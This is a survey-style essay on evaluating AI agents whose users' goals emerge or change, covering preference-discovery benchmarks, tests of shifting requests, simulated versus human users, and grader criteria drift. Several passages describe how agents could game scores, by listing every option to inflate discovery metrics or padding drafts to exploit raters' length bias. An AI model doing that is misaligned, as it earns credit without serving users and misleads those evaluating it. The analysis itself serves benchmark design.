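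The same approach can work for writing, where there is no catalogue. *DimSteer* (Mallavarapu and Gu, 2026) used a small language model to write 30 versions of a text, identified the main ways they differed, and turned these into sliders with labels such as "Formality" or "Vividness". Sixteen people revised drafts both with the sliders and by typing instructions. All 16 agreed that the sliders controlled things they wanted to adjust, and 15 said they would not have thought to request the same changes in writing (the other was neutral). One person who wanted a storm description to feel more uncomfortable liked a slider called "Dissonance", explaining, "I couldn't think of how to describe it nor did I know to".

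Some of these preferences were already formed. Another participant had already said that a message needed "more seriousness" and recognised "Formality" as what they meant, so the slider only gave them a better word. People spent less time on each task and found it much less demanding with sliders than with typed instructions, but they rated their success about the same. Mallavarapu and Gu compared sliders with instructions that people had to think of themselves, not with an agent that asked good questions. A question such as "Should the storm feel more beautiful or more unsettling?" might have worked as well as the slider.

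Evidence suggests that when people don't know what they want, showing them options works better than asking open questions. There is much less evidence on how showing options compares with asking questions that include options.

### Would mentioning everything work?

If a user can form a preference only after seeing a feature, an agent might mention as many features as possible. All three benchmarks are vulnerable to this strategy in different ways.

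Kim and colleagues give credit if any option in a message matches, and the scores for wrong options add up. Four near misses score 4 × 0.25 = 1, enough to exceed practically any threshold. An agent could list a dog, a parrot, a hamster and a rabbit in one message, and a horse, a goldfish, a snake and a tortoise in the next, and the user would discover that they wanted a cat. The discovery score doesn't penalize length, although Kim and colleagues report token counts separately. The rule that users consider one aspect at a time limits this strategy, because the agent has to list variations on the right aspect. When Kim and colleagues removed that rule, the average scores of all four Llama versions rose by 5.7 to 7.4 points.

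In *ACCORD*'s shopping tasks, an agent that listed every available option for a few suitable products would do much better than one that listed random features, because the store has over a million products and only the exact value counts. For example, a message listing all the pack sizes of a protein powder would mention the 19-serving pack even if the agent had no insight into the buyer. In travel tasks, the agent could describe all 14 or so options for a booking in full. The benchmark limits the agent to 20 messages but doesn't penalise long ones. It also has no baseline agent that lists everything, so there is no way to tell how much of a good score such an agent could get.

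CoShop comes closest to testing this. Saracay and colleagues replaced the agents' item descriptions with automatic ones that listed every feature in the catalogue. With GPT-4.1-mini as the agent, the share of preferences that shoppers formed rose from 44% to 61%, and the agent's success rate rose from 36% to 46%. The researchers call the method crude and take the result as a sign that agents should describe items more fully. This is a fair reading, since the agents were leaving out useful information, but the result also means that an agent can improve its score without knowing which features matter to the shopper.

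The simulated shopper forms a lasting preference from a single mention of a feature, but a real shopper wouldn't absorb all 77 features that the catalogue records for clothes. Benchmark designers could make simulated users more realistic by letting them notice only a few features per message. They could also publish the score of an agent that lists features at random within the same word limit, so readers can see how much better the other agents do.

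## Do agents let go of the first request when the goal changes?

When a user asks for a story about a dog and then realises it should be about a cat, the agent has to take the dog out. This can be hard because the dog is still in the user's earlier messages, the old drafts and any plans the agent built around it. To test how well agents do this, researchers write conversations in which the request changes at set points, then check whether the agent's final answer fits the final request.

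### A task revealed in pieces

These tests grew out of one in which the user never changes their mind. In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) split ordinary tasks into fragments and had a simulated user reveal at most one per turn. In one maths problem, Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and the model has to work out how long he needs to make 60. In the split version, the user opens with "How long before Jay's ready for the snowball fight?" and supplies the numbers over the next few turns.

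By the end, the model has all the information it would have had in a single message. Yet across 15 models and six kinds of task, scores fell by an average of 39%. GPT-4.1, one of the best models in the study, fell from 96.6 to 72.6 on coding and from 93.0 to 46.0 on database queries. Models that received all the fragments at once, as a list, kept 95% of their original scores, so the rewording doesn't explain the drop.

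Laban and colleagues ran each conversation ten times. They measured ability by the 90th-percentile score, roughly a model's best run, and unreliability by the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. In the split version, ability fell by 16% on average and unreliability rose by 112%. For example, a model would match both averages if its 10th and 90th percentile scores were 71 and 95 with a single message, and 29 and 80 in the split version. The models could often still solve the task, but much less consistently.

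The transcripts suggest this happened because the models tended to answer before they had enough information, fill the gaps with assumptions, and then rely too heavily on their own wrong answers. This resembles first-request overfitting, except that the goal never changed. Restating the whole task at the end raised GPT-4o's score from 59.1 to 76.6, still well below the 93.0 it scored when given the whole task in a single message. A real agent can't use this remedy directly because it doesn't know which message will be the last. Repeating everything the user has said so far at every turn is more practical, but it raised the score only to 65.3.

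### Building a conversation backwards

A test in which the user's request changes needs a correct answer to the new request. Tack, Laban and Neville (2026), in *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent*, avoid writing new answers by taking an existing task with a known answer, making it the last turn of a conversation, and inventing earlier turns that lead up to it.

A language model, GPT 5.1, first separates the task into a goal and a set of conditions. The earlier turns then use three kinds of change:

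- **Reveal:** the user leaves out a condition and mentions it later.
- **Revision:** the user gives a wrong value for a condition and later corrects it.
- **Switch:** the user starts with a related task that shares some of the conditions, then moves to the real one.

One of the original tasks asks for the name of an ancient village in a National Historic Landmark that dates back to A.D. 1350, has a trail of 1,100 to 1,500 feet, and lies 34 to 36 miles from Santa Fe's airport. GPT 5.1 generated a wrong date, A.D. 1400, and an earlier question about which landmarks near Santa Fe protect ancestral Pueblo sites.

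A conversation built from these parts could start with the question about landmarks and the wrong date. The user then fills in the rest of that question, such as the requirement that the site be open to day visitors. Next they ask for the name of the village instead, correct the date to 1350, and finally mention the trail and the distance from the airport. The request now matches the original task, so the original answer is still correct and the original grader can mark the agent's response.

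Each message contains only what is new. When the user mentions the trail, the agent has to remember that the question is now about a village and that 1350 has replaced 1400. Tack and colleagues also had a model check that the invented conditions didn't change the answer to the final task.

The method has two weaknesses. It doesn't score the agent's work before the last turn, and the newest value is always the right one. An agent could therefore handle every revision perfectly by keeping the latest value of every detail, whereas real people sometimes go back to their first idea.

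### How much scores fell

Tack and colleagues used 200 grade-school maths problems, 100 database queries, 100 difficult web searches and 50 software tasks. In the main experiment, each conversation contained two changes of each kind. The table shows the percentage of tasks each model got right with a single message, then the percentage after six changes.

| Model | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software |
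|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT 5.1 | 98.0 → 82.0 | 72 → 66 | 49 → 34 | 72 → 0 |
| GPT 5.2 | 99.0 → 83.0 | 77 → 61 | 53 → 50 | 80 → 62 |
| GPT 5.5 | 99.0 → 80.5 | 80 → 71 | 65 → 57 | 86 → 80 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 98.0 → 82.0 | 75 → 72 | 51 → 40 | 86 → 84 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 96.5 → 78.5 | 76 → 53 | 36 → 15 | 76 → 76 |
| Grok 4.20 | 97.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 67 | 50 → 33 | 84 → 0 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 97.0 → 75.5 | 72 → 66 | 44 → 30 | 82 → 70 |
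| Kimi K2.6 | 96.5 → 79.5 | 75 → 68 | 55 → 52 | 86 → 72 |
| Mistral Large 3 | 95.5 → 73.5 | 61 → 56 | 17 → 5 | 56 → 0 |

The maths results are the clearest. GPT 5.5 lost 37 of the 200 problems, although they are easy for every model in the table. The software results are much less certain because each task is worth two points. Gemini 3.1 Pro's score dropped by one task and GPT 5.5's by three, so either drop could be chance.

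The three zeros probably reflect the test's limits more than how well the models understood the request. Agents could make 100 tool calls per turn, and Tack and colleagues found that several, including GPT 5.1, ran out. Fewer than 4 of every 100 calls ran or edited code, and the rest searched or read files. They raised the limit to 200 for DeepSeek V3.2 and Kimi K2.6, which hit the original limit more readily. DeepSeek's unchanged score therefore came with twice GPT 5.1's limit.

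### Corrections and changes of task

Tack and colleagues also tested each kind of change separately. These are GPT 5.5's scores:

| Changes | Maths | Database queries | Web search | Software |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 99.0 | 80 | 65 | 86 |
| Two reveals | 96.0 | 76 | 46 | 80 |
| Two revisions | 97.0 | 77 | 61 | 90 |
| Two switches | 87.5 | 65 | 62 | 82 |
| All six | 80.5 | 71 | 57 | 80 |

Revisions, which most resemble a user changing a preference, did little damage. When the user said a value was wrong and gave the right one, GPT 5.5 nearly always used the new one. Switches were the most harmful change in maths and database queries, perhaps because the agent has to decide which parts of the old task still apply.

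Tack and colleagues say switches are consistently the hardest change, but in web search GPT 5.5's score fell 19 points with reveals and only 3 with switches. Adding four more changes to the two reveals raised its score from 46 to 57. There were only 100 tasks, so some of this is probably noise. The extra turns may also have helped, since each allowed another 50 searches.

In maths, GPT 5.1's score fell when the user made more changes, but not when the conversation only got longer. It scored 87.0 in four-turn conversations with one change of each kind. It scored 87.5 when the user repeated earlier messages to stretch these conversations to seven turns, and 82.0 when the extra turns contained new changes instead.

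Part of the problem is that models lose track of what the user wants. When asked after each turn to state the current request, GPT 5.1 was right 96% of the time in maths conversations with two revisions and 82% of the time in those with two switches. In database conversations with two switches, reminding GPT 5.5 of the full, correct request at every turn raised its score from 65 to 75, recovering 10 of the 15 points it had lost. It still lost the other five despite having the correct request.

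Extra reasoning didn't help GPT 5.1, which scored 83.0 without it and 82.0 with it in maths conversations where the goal changes. Training was more promising. After fewer than 50 steps on such conversations, the small model Qwen3-4B improved from 64 to 76 on them and kept its score on ordinary problems.

### When the user withdraws a requirement

Users also drop requirements without replacing them, as the café owner did with the animated banner. *When Users Change Their Minds* (Zhang, Cao and colleagues, 2026) includes such cases in its benchmark, IntentFlux. The simulated user may ask for one programming language and later switch to another, or impose a constraint and later withdraw it. The benchmark includes a withdrawn constraint only if obeying it would change the grader's verdict, so an agent that still obeys it gets the task wrong.

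The losses were much larger than those for Tack and colleagues' revisions. The table shows the share of the 125 test tasks that models got completely right. Full marks are hard to get on the 42 tasks that involve summaries or descriptions of data, so a score of about 0.6 is good.

| Model | Single message | Fewest changes | Most changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 0.592 | 0.344 | 0.184 |
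| GPT-5.4 | 0.608 | 0.376 | 0.224 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 0.632 | 0.384 | 0.264 |

Zhang and colleagues tested whether conversation length alone could explain this. In a control condition, the user gave the whole final request in the first message and then sent neutral messages confirming that nothing had changed. Qwen3.5-122B averaged 0.778 with a single message, 0.734 in these longer conversations, and 0.469 when the request changed. Length therefore accounts for little of the overall loss.

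The control leaves another explanation open, though, because the agent in the stable conversation had the complete request in one place, whereas the agent in the changing conversation had to assemble it from many messages. Having to assemble the request may explain some of the gap, since Laban and colleagues found this problem in 2025 in conversations where no user changed their mind. A better control would reveal the final request over the same number of turns without replacing or withdrawing any details.

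The agents' mistakes also didn't always come from following old requests. Agents often correctly left out what the user had withdrawn. In tasks that involved calling software tools, a common mistake was to pick up the replacement value but put it in the wrong field.

Zhang and colleagues tried to fix the problem with a separate tracker that maintains a list of current requirements and removes conclusions based on old ones. The tracker raised Qwen3.5-122B's average score from 0.367 to 0.467, while a perfectly accurate list raised it to 0.549. The tracker closed about a quarter of the gap to the single-message score, and the perfect list closed less than half. Prompting the model to recap the conversation worked about as well as the tracker when both used the same amount of computation.

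They also found that a test can accidentally hide the failure. In a live booking test, the agent scored 0.697 when the request stayed the same and 0.594 when it changed. The score rose to 0.720 when the simulated user ended the conversation by restating the final request, because the agent no longer had to keep track of the change itself.

### Telling an update from an interruption

A new requirement also interrupts the agent. If its work then gets worse, the agent may have failed to adapt to the requirement, or any message at that point might have disrupted it. *SovereignPA-Bench* (Liu, 2026) uses a reminder condition to try to separate these explanations. Liu first published the benchmark in July 2026 and has since rebuilt it and replaced all of the original results.

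The agent makes bookings for a scripted user, who might want, for example, the cheapest hotel room with free cancellation. Each booking comes in several versions that differ in one respect. In the update version, the user sends a message after the agent's first action to add a requirement, such as breakfast. In the reminder version, the user sends a message of the same form at the same point, but it only repeats that cancellation must be free. In the control version, the user sends no further message.

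If any message disrupts the agent, the reminder should hurt performance as much as the update does. If only the update hurts performance, the new content is the problem. The comparison can also reveal a benefit, because any message may draw the agent's attention back to what the user wants.

Liu tested 17 openly available models on 151 situations. A booking counted as a success only if the agent chose the right option, shared no unnecessary personal details, got any permission it needed and reported honestly. Compared with the control, the reminder raised the success rate by 2 points, which could be chance, and the update raised it by 10.

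The update helped by narrowing the choice to one suitable option. Before it, several options met the user's requirement, and agents were often drawn to a more expensive one with the best rating. The new requirement ruled that option out, and bookings of it fell from 13.3% with the reminder to 1.6% with the update. Many agents did respond to the change: they booked the newly correct option in 53.8% of the update runs, compared with 9.1% in the control, and in the rest of the update runs they booked something else or nothing.

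The reminder controls for the interruption but not for the difficulty of the task. To control for both, Liu would need another version in which the user states both requirements at the start. Comparing that version with the update would show whether hearing a requirement late makes agents worse at following it.

The reminder's one clear effect was to cut bookings of the cheapest option, which broke the user's requirement, from 14.4% to 4.2%. The agents already had this requirement in writing, so they had been overlooking it. Adding an outdated preference to the agent's memory raised violations of the current requirement only slightly, from 19% to 21%, which could be chance. Each note had a date, which probably made it easy to tell which one was current.

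### Do early designs make later changes costly?

So far, the agent has had little to undo. In software, an agent that fits its design too closely to the first request may make later requests harder to meet. *SlopCodeBench* (Orlanski, Roy and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 36 programming problems that grow over 196 stages in total. At each stage, a fresh agent session receives a new specification and the code from the previous stage.

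One problem starts with a tool that searches Python files for exact text or simple patterns. The next stage adds JavaScript and C++. The third requires searches based on the structure of the code, which simple text patterns can't handle. Later stages add automatic fixes and three more languages. An agent that wrote the first version only for Python has to rewrite much of it, while one that separated the language-specific parts can extend it.

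No agent solved any problem from start to finish. The best, GPT 5.5, passed every test at 14.8% of stages. This score is harsh because the tests for each stage include the earlier ones, so a single early bug can make every later stage fail. Without the earlier tests, GPT 5.5 passed 28.1% of stages. Across models, the average cost of a stage rose 2.2-fold from the first to the last.

Orlanski and colleagues' analysis gives only weak support to the idea that poor early design causes the rising cost. They measured structural erosion, which is how much of a program's complexity sits in a few overgrown functions. Erosion got worse in 77% of runs, but it had almost no correlation with whether the next stage passed (−0.018) and only a weak one with what the next stage cost (0.167). The number of lines of code predicted cost much better (0.502), but a program that does more will usually be longer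 even if it is very well designed.

Telling GPT 5.5 to avoid bad habits cut the erosion in its code from 0.49 to 0.21. But it then passed 9.2% of stages instead of 14.8%, and each stage cost slightly more, so code that was tidier by this measure didn't make later changes easier.

*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (Cuadron and Gupta, November 2026) ran a more direct test by giving agents the same requests on different code. It used 280 chains of 20 requests from the histories of real software projects. When earlier requests had passed all their tests, agents did almost as well on their own code as on code by the projects' developers, with an average difference of one percentage point across 11 models.

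Undetected mistakes mattered far more. After one, agents failed the next request 18 percentage points more often. Some of this increase is because harder requests come in clusters, but agents still failed the same requests 9 to 19 points less often when they started from the developers' code.

Cuadron and Gupta found that ten models completed 95% of requests given one at a time, but only 51% of the full chains. This comparison makes the decline look worse than it is, because an agent with an independent 95% chance of success on each request would complete 20 in a row only 36% of the time. The 51% average is higher than that because agents could repair earlier mistakes before the end. Claude Opus 5.5 completed the most chains, at 66.7%, and GPT-6 Astra completed 53.2%.

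For nearly every model, the most common mistake was breaking something the new request hadn't mentioned, which happened in 23% to 43% of attempts at a chain, depending on the model. These agents let go of too much, which is the coding version of latest-comment overfitting.

The result is reassuring about agents' designs, but every chain began with a project that people had already built, so people had made the most important design choices. SlopCodeBench lets agents make those choices but never compares their programs with a well-designed alternative. It is therefore still uncertain whether an agent's first design makes later changes harder. To find out, researchers could take several correct first versions of the same program, each designed differently, and measure how much work the same later changes require.

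### Users who follow a script

In all these tests, the changes follow a script that doesn't depend on what the agent made. Tack and colleagues schedule every change before the conversation begins. In their web-search conversations, a language model can reword the user's messages to respond to the agent's last reply, but it can't change their content. In Liu's test, the user adds the new requirement after the agent's first action, whatever that action was. In SlopCodeBench, the next specification is the same no matter how good the previous program was.

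The scripts also contain unusually frequent changes. Each of Tack and colleagues' main conversations has two revisions and two changes of task in seven turns, whereas real reversals were rare in the human writing study that checked for them. Such frequent changes are reasonable for a stress test, but they make the size of the drop a poor estimate of how often ordinary users would encounter the problem.

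In other ways, scripted users are too easy to follow. They announce corrections with phrases such as "Wait, I need to correct that" and then give the new value. The essay writer could say only that a draft felt too distant, and the agent had to work out which earlier instruction no longer applied. GPT 5.5's good results on revisions may not carry over to users like the essay writer.

Cuadron and Gupta came closest to simulating a user who reacts. In one experiment, they told agents whenever a request failed verification and allowed one repair, which raised the share of completed chains from 51% to 59%. With two of the models, naming the failed tests once helped about as much as three rounds of feedback that didn't name them. But the feedback only told agents that they had missed a fixed target, and nobody looked at the program and decided that they wanted something else.

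With a script, the agent also can't influence when the user changes their mind. The café owner lost interest in the banner only after seeing drafts, but a scripted owner would drop it in the fourth message even if no draft had included a banner. An agent that showed a rough version of the banner before building the rest of the page around it would save a real owner time but get no credit in any of these tests.

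## Can a simulated user stand in for a person?

A real café owner, unlike a scripted one, can react to what an agent has made, but a test maker has to find and pay a different person for each agent. Most benchmarks therefore use a user simulator.

Simulated users are attractive mainly because they are cheaper than people. *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports that a maths tutoring conversation cost $5.33 with a person and $0.09 with its best simulator. Evaluators can also give a simulator the same brief for every agent they test, and use that brief as an answer key. People are less consistent. When two people in the study wrote about the same topic with the same assistant, their ratings of the assistant differed by more than one point out of ten in 42% of cases.

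A simulator saves money on each conversation, but researchers still have to check whether it is any good. Dou and colleagues spent about $10,000 collecting human conversations and about $50,000 running models, mostly because they tried so many simulators and raters.

### How simulated users differ from people

In *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026) had 451 people play customers in τ-bench, a benchmark in which an agent handles requests to an airline or a shop. They also had 31 simulators play customers in the same 165 tasks. The table compares the people's messages with those of GPT-4o (2024) in the same role.

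| Share of the user's messages that | People | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| have three words or fewer | 29.0% | 1.0% |
| contain a polite phrase | 15.3% | 49.0% |
| express uncertainty | 7.3% | 14.6% |
| propose a different approach | 8.4% | 19.1% |

In one task, a customer wants to return an air purifier. When the agent asked for a name and postcode, the human customer typed only "Daiki Johnson 80273", and the conversation took eight turns. GPT-4o, playing the same customer, answered in full sentences, volunteered that it didn't remember the order number, and finished in three turns. GPT-4o made the agent's job easier because the agent had to ask for very little.

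Simulators can also slip out of the user's role. In *Flipping the Dialogue* (Naous, Laban and colleagues, 2025), simulated users asked a quiz question, and the assistant replied that it didn't know and asked them for the answer. GPT-4o, playing the user, tried to answer in 61% of cases. If an agent asked what the user thought of a web page, a simulator like this might design part of the page instead of giving an opinion.

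Telling a simulator to act more like a person doesn't reliably help. Zhou, Sun and colleagues told a GPT-5-mini simulator to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, push back and show frustration. Its share of polite messages fell from 44% to 28%, closer to the human figure of 11% on those tasks. But it expressed uncertainty about twice as often as people did, and its overall resemblance to them fell from 70.9 to 64.6 out of 100. They tested only one prompt, on 50 tasks, so a better prompt might work.

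### How far off are the scores?

In the same study, an agent running GPT-5.2 completed 63.6% of tasks with human customers. It did better with most general-purpose simulators, reaching 77.8% with the most helpful ones.

Tests with simulated users can underestimate an agent's success on some tasks and overestimate it on others. In *Lost in Simulation*, Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026) tested a GPT-4o agent on 18 of τ-bench's shop tasks with participants from the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. They had first run the tasks five times with a simulated user and picked three tasks at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%, so the simulated average was 50%. The average with American participants was close to that, at 45.2%, but the gaps were larger within some groups of tasks. With people, the agent succeeded 30.8% of the time on the tasks it had always failed in simulation,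 and 39.0% of the time on those with a simulated success rate of 60%.

Chance probably explains part of the first gap. When an agent fails a task five times out of five, bad luck has often contributed, so the agent would tend to do better on further attempts with any user. That doesn't explain the second gap, although each level contained only three tasks.

The error also varied with the user's dialect. Averaged over the difficulty levels, simulated success rates were off by 11.7 percentage points for speakers of Standard American English and by 20.3 for speakers of African American Vernacular English.

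Simulated conversations also failed for different reasons. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations with simulated users and 45 with people, and blamed the agent alone for 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the human ones. Human users more often caused the failure, by misunderstanding something or doing only part of the task. A developer who studied only the simulated failures would spend too much time on the agent's execution and too little on helping confused customers.

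To build a better user simulator, Naous and colleagues trained a small model, UserLM-8b, on 343,951 real ChatGPT conversations to produce the user's side. When it replaced GPT-4o as the user in maths and coding tasks, a GPT-4o assistant's score fell from 74.6% to 57.4%. They interpret the lower score as a more realistic estimate of the assistant's performance.

The lower score with UserLM-8b may be closer to what agents would get with real people, but no people did those tasks, so there is nothing to compare it with. UserLM-8b also made demands that weren't in its brief far more often than GPT-4o did, such as forbidding the assistant to use certain built-in functions. Real users do this, but so does a small model that isn't following its instructions. Zhou, Sun and colleagues tested 31 simulators for resemblance to people. UserLM-8b scored 62.0, compared with 76.0 for the best simulator,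 DeepSeek-V3.1, and 92.7 for groups of people compared with one another. The researchers attribute the low success rates of agents that talked to UserLM-8b to its trouble following complex role-playing instructions, so a simulator that makes agents fail more often isn't necessarily more like a person.

Training may be more useful for simulating people's opinions. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) had simulators rate conversations collected by Dou and colleagues. At every model size, the trained simulators' ratings tracked the human ratings better than prompted models' ratings did. However, the simulators were reading existing conversations, which is easier than holding realistic ones.

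### Do simulators rank agents correctly?

If a simulator raised every agent's score by 14 points, it would still be useful for choosing between agents. The human trials on τ-bench can't show whether the increase is the same for every agent, because each trial used only one. It may not be the same on tasks that test elicitation, since a simulated user who volunteers everything helps an agent that never asks questions more than one that asks good questions, and so narrows the gap between their scores.

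Dou and colleagues compared nine language models from 2024 as assistants. In their study, 107 people held 909 conversations with the models, either working through a maths problem or writing a document, and rated each conversation. Simulated users then did the same tasks, and GPT-4o rated the results. Some simulators had a profile of the person they were imitating, which GPT-4o had extracted from that person's real conversation.

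The table shows how well simulated and human ratings of interaction quality agreed, measured by rank correlation, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The middle column averages conversations within 27 groups, defined by assistant and by difficulty or document type.

| Simulator | Single conversations | 27 groups | Nine assistants |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maths, no profile | 0.27 | 0.61 | 0.97 |
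| Maths, best profile | 0.36 | 0.77 | 0.88 |
| Writing, no profile | 0.31 | 0.55 | 0.22 |
| Writing, best profile | 0.33 | 0.70 | 0.37 |

In maths, both simulators ranked the nine assistants in nearly the right order. They ranked them badly in writing, but seven of the nine had average human ratings between 8.45 and 8.82 out of 10, so the human ranking of those seven is largely noise. The simulators still identified the one assistant that people clearly disliked.

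When Dou and colleagues used their best writing simulator to compare 18 assistants, including GPT-5 and Claude 4.1 Opus, 17 of them scored between 8.82 and 9.10 for interaction. This suggests that simulators can separate good assistants from bad ones but not good ones from each other.

The goals in the writing task are also less emergent than they seem. Each participant had to answer at least six questions about the planned document before the conversation started, which probably settled some preferences early. The profiles also come from finished conversations. If a person discovered in the fourth round that they wanted a restrained tone, the simulator may start with that preference already formed but not yet disclosed.

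*PRISM-X* (Kirk, Liu and colleagues, 2026) found the same contrast between averages and individuals with many more people. In the study, 530 participants from 52 countries talked to four language models side by side without knowing which was which. GPT-4o then simulated each participant, using their demographics and their own description of their values and how they wanted AI to behave. Overall, the simulated participants ranked the four models in the same order as the real participants did.

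A simulated participant had the same favourite model as its human counterpart only 32% of the time, compared with 25% for random guessing. Agreement rose to 40% when GPT-4o read the person's actual conversations instead of holding its own. People's own ratings and rankings gave the same favourite 69% of the time, so 69% is a more reasonable target than 100%.

Getting the average right may be enough for a company choosing a model for millions of people. But elicitation aims to find out how one person differs from the average, and the simulators were poor at reproducing those differences. Simulators distort absolute scores but usually preserve large differences between agents. Small differences in simulated scores are weak evidence about which agent people would prefer.

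### What the safeguards catch

Test makers commonly use three safeguards with simulated users. The first is a rule about when the user may reveal something, which can stop it from leaking its brief. In *ACCORD*, for example, some preferences stay secret until the agent mentions the feature. The second is a scoring rule, such as *π-Bench*'s proactivity score, which gives no credit for requirements that the user had to volunteer, so a talkative user can't make a passive agent look proactive. The third is a fixed script, like those of Tack and colleagues, which can't leak its later lines. None of the three makes the user object to bad work.

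The second safeguard is another model that checks the simulated user's behaviour against the brief. It can catch a simulated user that changes the goal, forgets a requirement or starts acting as the assistant. To test how well such checks work, Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, made ten faulty versions of a simulator, including one that approved broken work and one that favoured a particular agent. They applied four existing methods for judging simulators. Two methods detected six of the faults, one detected five and one detected none. All four missed the favouritism, although it changed the agents' ranks.

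One method, VISTA, checks whether users are consistent with their specifications. It nearly always gave higher scores to a group of simulated users who approved broken work than to a group who didn't, perhaps because a user who accepts everything has few chances to contradict the specifications.

Zhou, Hsu and colleagues' set of measures detected all ten faults, but they designed both the faults and the measures, so the measures may do worse on faults they didn't think of. When every user in a group approved broken work, the measures of group behaviour picked them out perfectly, but they did no better than chance when only half the group did so. Making simulated users leave too early made the group look more human on some measures, because the normal simulator's conversations ran longer than those of real people.

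They also applied their measures to six simulators, using 351 real sessions in which people had built things such as web apps, games and design assets with agents. These sessions are closer to work with emergent goals than anything in τ-bench. The simulator from SimulatorArena agreed most with the reference ranking of agents, but another behaved more like the original users, so a less lifelike simulator can be better at ranking agents. The reference ranking has a weakness, because the same judge, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labelled the reactions of both the real and the simulated users. If it mislabelled both in the same way, the agreement would look better than it is.

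The third safeguard is to rerun the test with a different model as the simulator. Seshadri and colleagues kept a GPT-4o agent and changed only the model that played the customer. The agent's success rate on 115 shop tasks was 67.0% with Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 75.9% with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Reporting just one of these figures to a decimal place gives a false impression of precision.

Swapping is also the best way to check whether a simulator favours agents from its own model family, as long as the test includes agents from both families. Suppose two agents get these invented scores:

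| Simulated user | Agent A | Agent B |
|---|---|---|
| From A's family | 72 | 66 |
| From B's family | 68 | 74 |

Each agent outscores the other when paired with the simulator related to it, so the test can't show which agent is better. If the second row were 78 and 72 instead, the second simulator would just be easier to satisfy, and A would lead by six points with either simulator.

There is little direct evidence that favouritism of this kind is common. Dou and colleagues found that GPT-4o rated its own tutoring highest, but three of the other four models they tried as raters also rated GPT-4o's tutoring highest. Swapping simulators also can't catch an error they all share. If they all reveal too much too early, their results will agree but still be wrong, so claims about real users need to be tested with real users.

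### Tests with real people

Collaborative Gym, by Shao and colleagues (2025), is a test environment that works with both simulated and real users. The person and the agent share a workspace, and either can act without waiting for the other. Together they plan a trip, analyse tables of data or write the related-work section of a research paper. In tests using models from 2024, real users preferred the collaborative result to the work of an agent alone in 86% of travel plans, 74% of data analyses and 66% of related-work sections.

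These percentages cover only sessions that produced a finished result, so they leave out people who gave up or ran out of time. The comparison also shows that collaboration helped, but not why, since the result would improve whether a person typed in what they already knew they wanted or worked it out from a draft.

How much a human test can show depends heavily on how many people take part. If 50 people compared two pieces of work and 66% preferred one, the 95% margin of error would be about 13 percentage points. That result would be enough to tell which piece is better, but not by how much.

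Comparing two interactive agents takes more people, because nobody can discover the same preference twice and each agent therefore needs its own group. If the agents' true success rates are *p*₁ and *p*₂, a standard approximation for the number of sessions each one needs is

*n* ≈ 7.84 × [*p*₁(1 − *p*₁) + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)] / (*p*₁ − *p*₂)²

A test needs about 90 sessions per agent to have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 70% and 50% at the usual 5% significance level. It needs about 385 per agent if the difference is between 60% and 50%. At the $6.50 that Dou and colleagues paid for a writing session, the first comparison would cost about $1,200 and the second about $5,000. With 25 people per agent, a test could reliably detect only differences of about 35 points or more.

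Kirk and colleagues used their participants more efficiently because each one tried all four models. They paid £12 an hour for an average of 52 minutes, or about £5,500 for 530 people. Even so, they struggled to tell which of their two best models people preferred. Participants chose these models' first responses as their favourites in 31.8% and 28.5% of about 2,000 trials, a difference on the edge of statistical significance.

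These costs are modest for an AI company, but they rise quickly if the test needs game designers or scientists, or if the goal takes weeks to emerge. Zhou, Sun and colleagues recommend that researchers use simulators to compare agents broadly, have people do a smaller set of easy and hard tasks from each domain, and then report whether the ranking holds.

Hired participants don't necessarily behave like real users. The τ-bench participants were acting out a brief, so they had preferences to reveal to the agent but didn't have to work out what they wanted. Zhou, Sun and colleagues also used GPT-5 to screen out conversations with poor role-playing. In a check of 51 conversations, GPT-5 rejected 6 of the 40 that a researcher considered acceptable. If those 6 were messier than the rest, the human baseline is also slightly tidier than it should be.

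### When the grader's criteria change

A realistic simulated user is little help if the grading is wrong. Zhou, Sun and colleagues had both the participants and GPT-5.1 rate the same conversations. GPT-5.1 rated the experience higher than the participants did, particularly on how human the agent seemed and whether the customer would use it again. Its overall scores were too high by 18% of the scale. But its ratings of whether the agent had completed the task were slightly lower than people's, so subtracting a fixed amount from all its ratings wouldn't correct them.

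τ-bench's own grader is a program that checks whether the agent left the database in the right state. It disagreed with people even more. Of the conversations it failed, people considered 71% successful, and of those it passed, they considered 33% failures or only partial successes. People aren't always right about this. A customer can't see the database, and may believe an agent that wrongly says the refund has gone through. But a customer can notice that the agent was tiresome to deal with, which the program can't.

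Human ratings have biases too. In Kirk and colleagues' experiment, every extra 100 characters in a first response multiplied its odds of being chosen by 1.57. Longer answers may have been more useful, but an agent could exploit this preference by padding its drafts.

More accurate judges would reduce these errors, but they wouldn't solve the problem that *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar et al., 2024) named criteria drift. People need criteria to grade outputs, but grading changes those criteria.

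When a goal emerges through feedback, a rubric written in advance measures how well the work fits the first request. Suppose the essay writer decides, before seeing any drafts, that the essay should describe a hard lesson, be personal and be vivid. The overwrought draft meets all three criteria. After reading it, the writer replaces "vivid" with "restrained", and the same draft now meets two. The writer was sincere both times. A judge that applied the original list perfectly would still give the overwrought draft full marks and would mark down the essay the writer finally chose.

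Drift also makes comparisons unfair. If the writer grades one agent's essay on Monday and another's on Tuesday, the writer may hold the second to a stricter standard because of what they learned from the first.

The person who made the request could grade all the drafts at the end, including the early ones, in random order and without knowing which agent wrote them. They are the only person who knows what the goal became, and they would apply the same criteria to every draft. But requesters may go easy on work they helped to make. If each agent also has its own group of users, the groups may finish with different criteria, and an agent could score higher because its users ended up wanting something easier.

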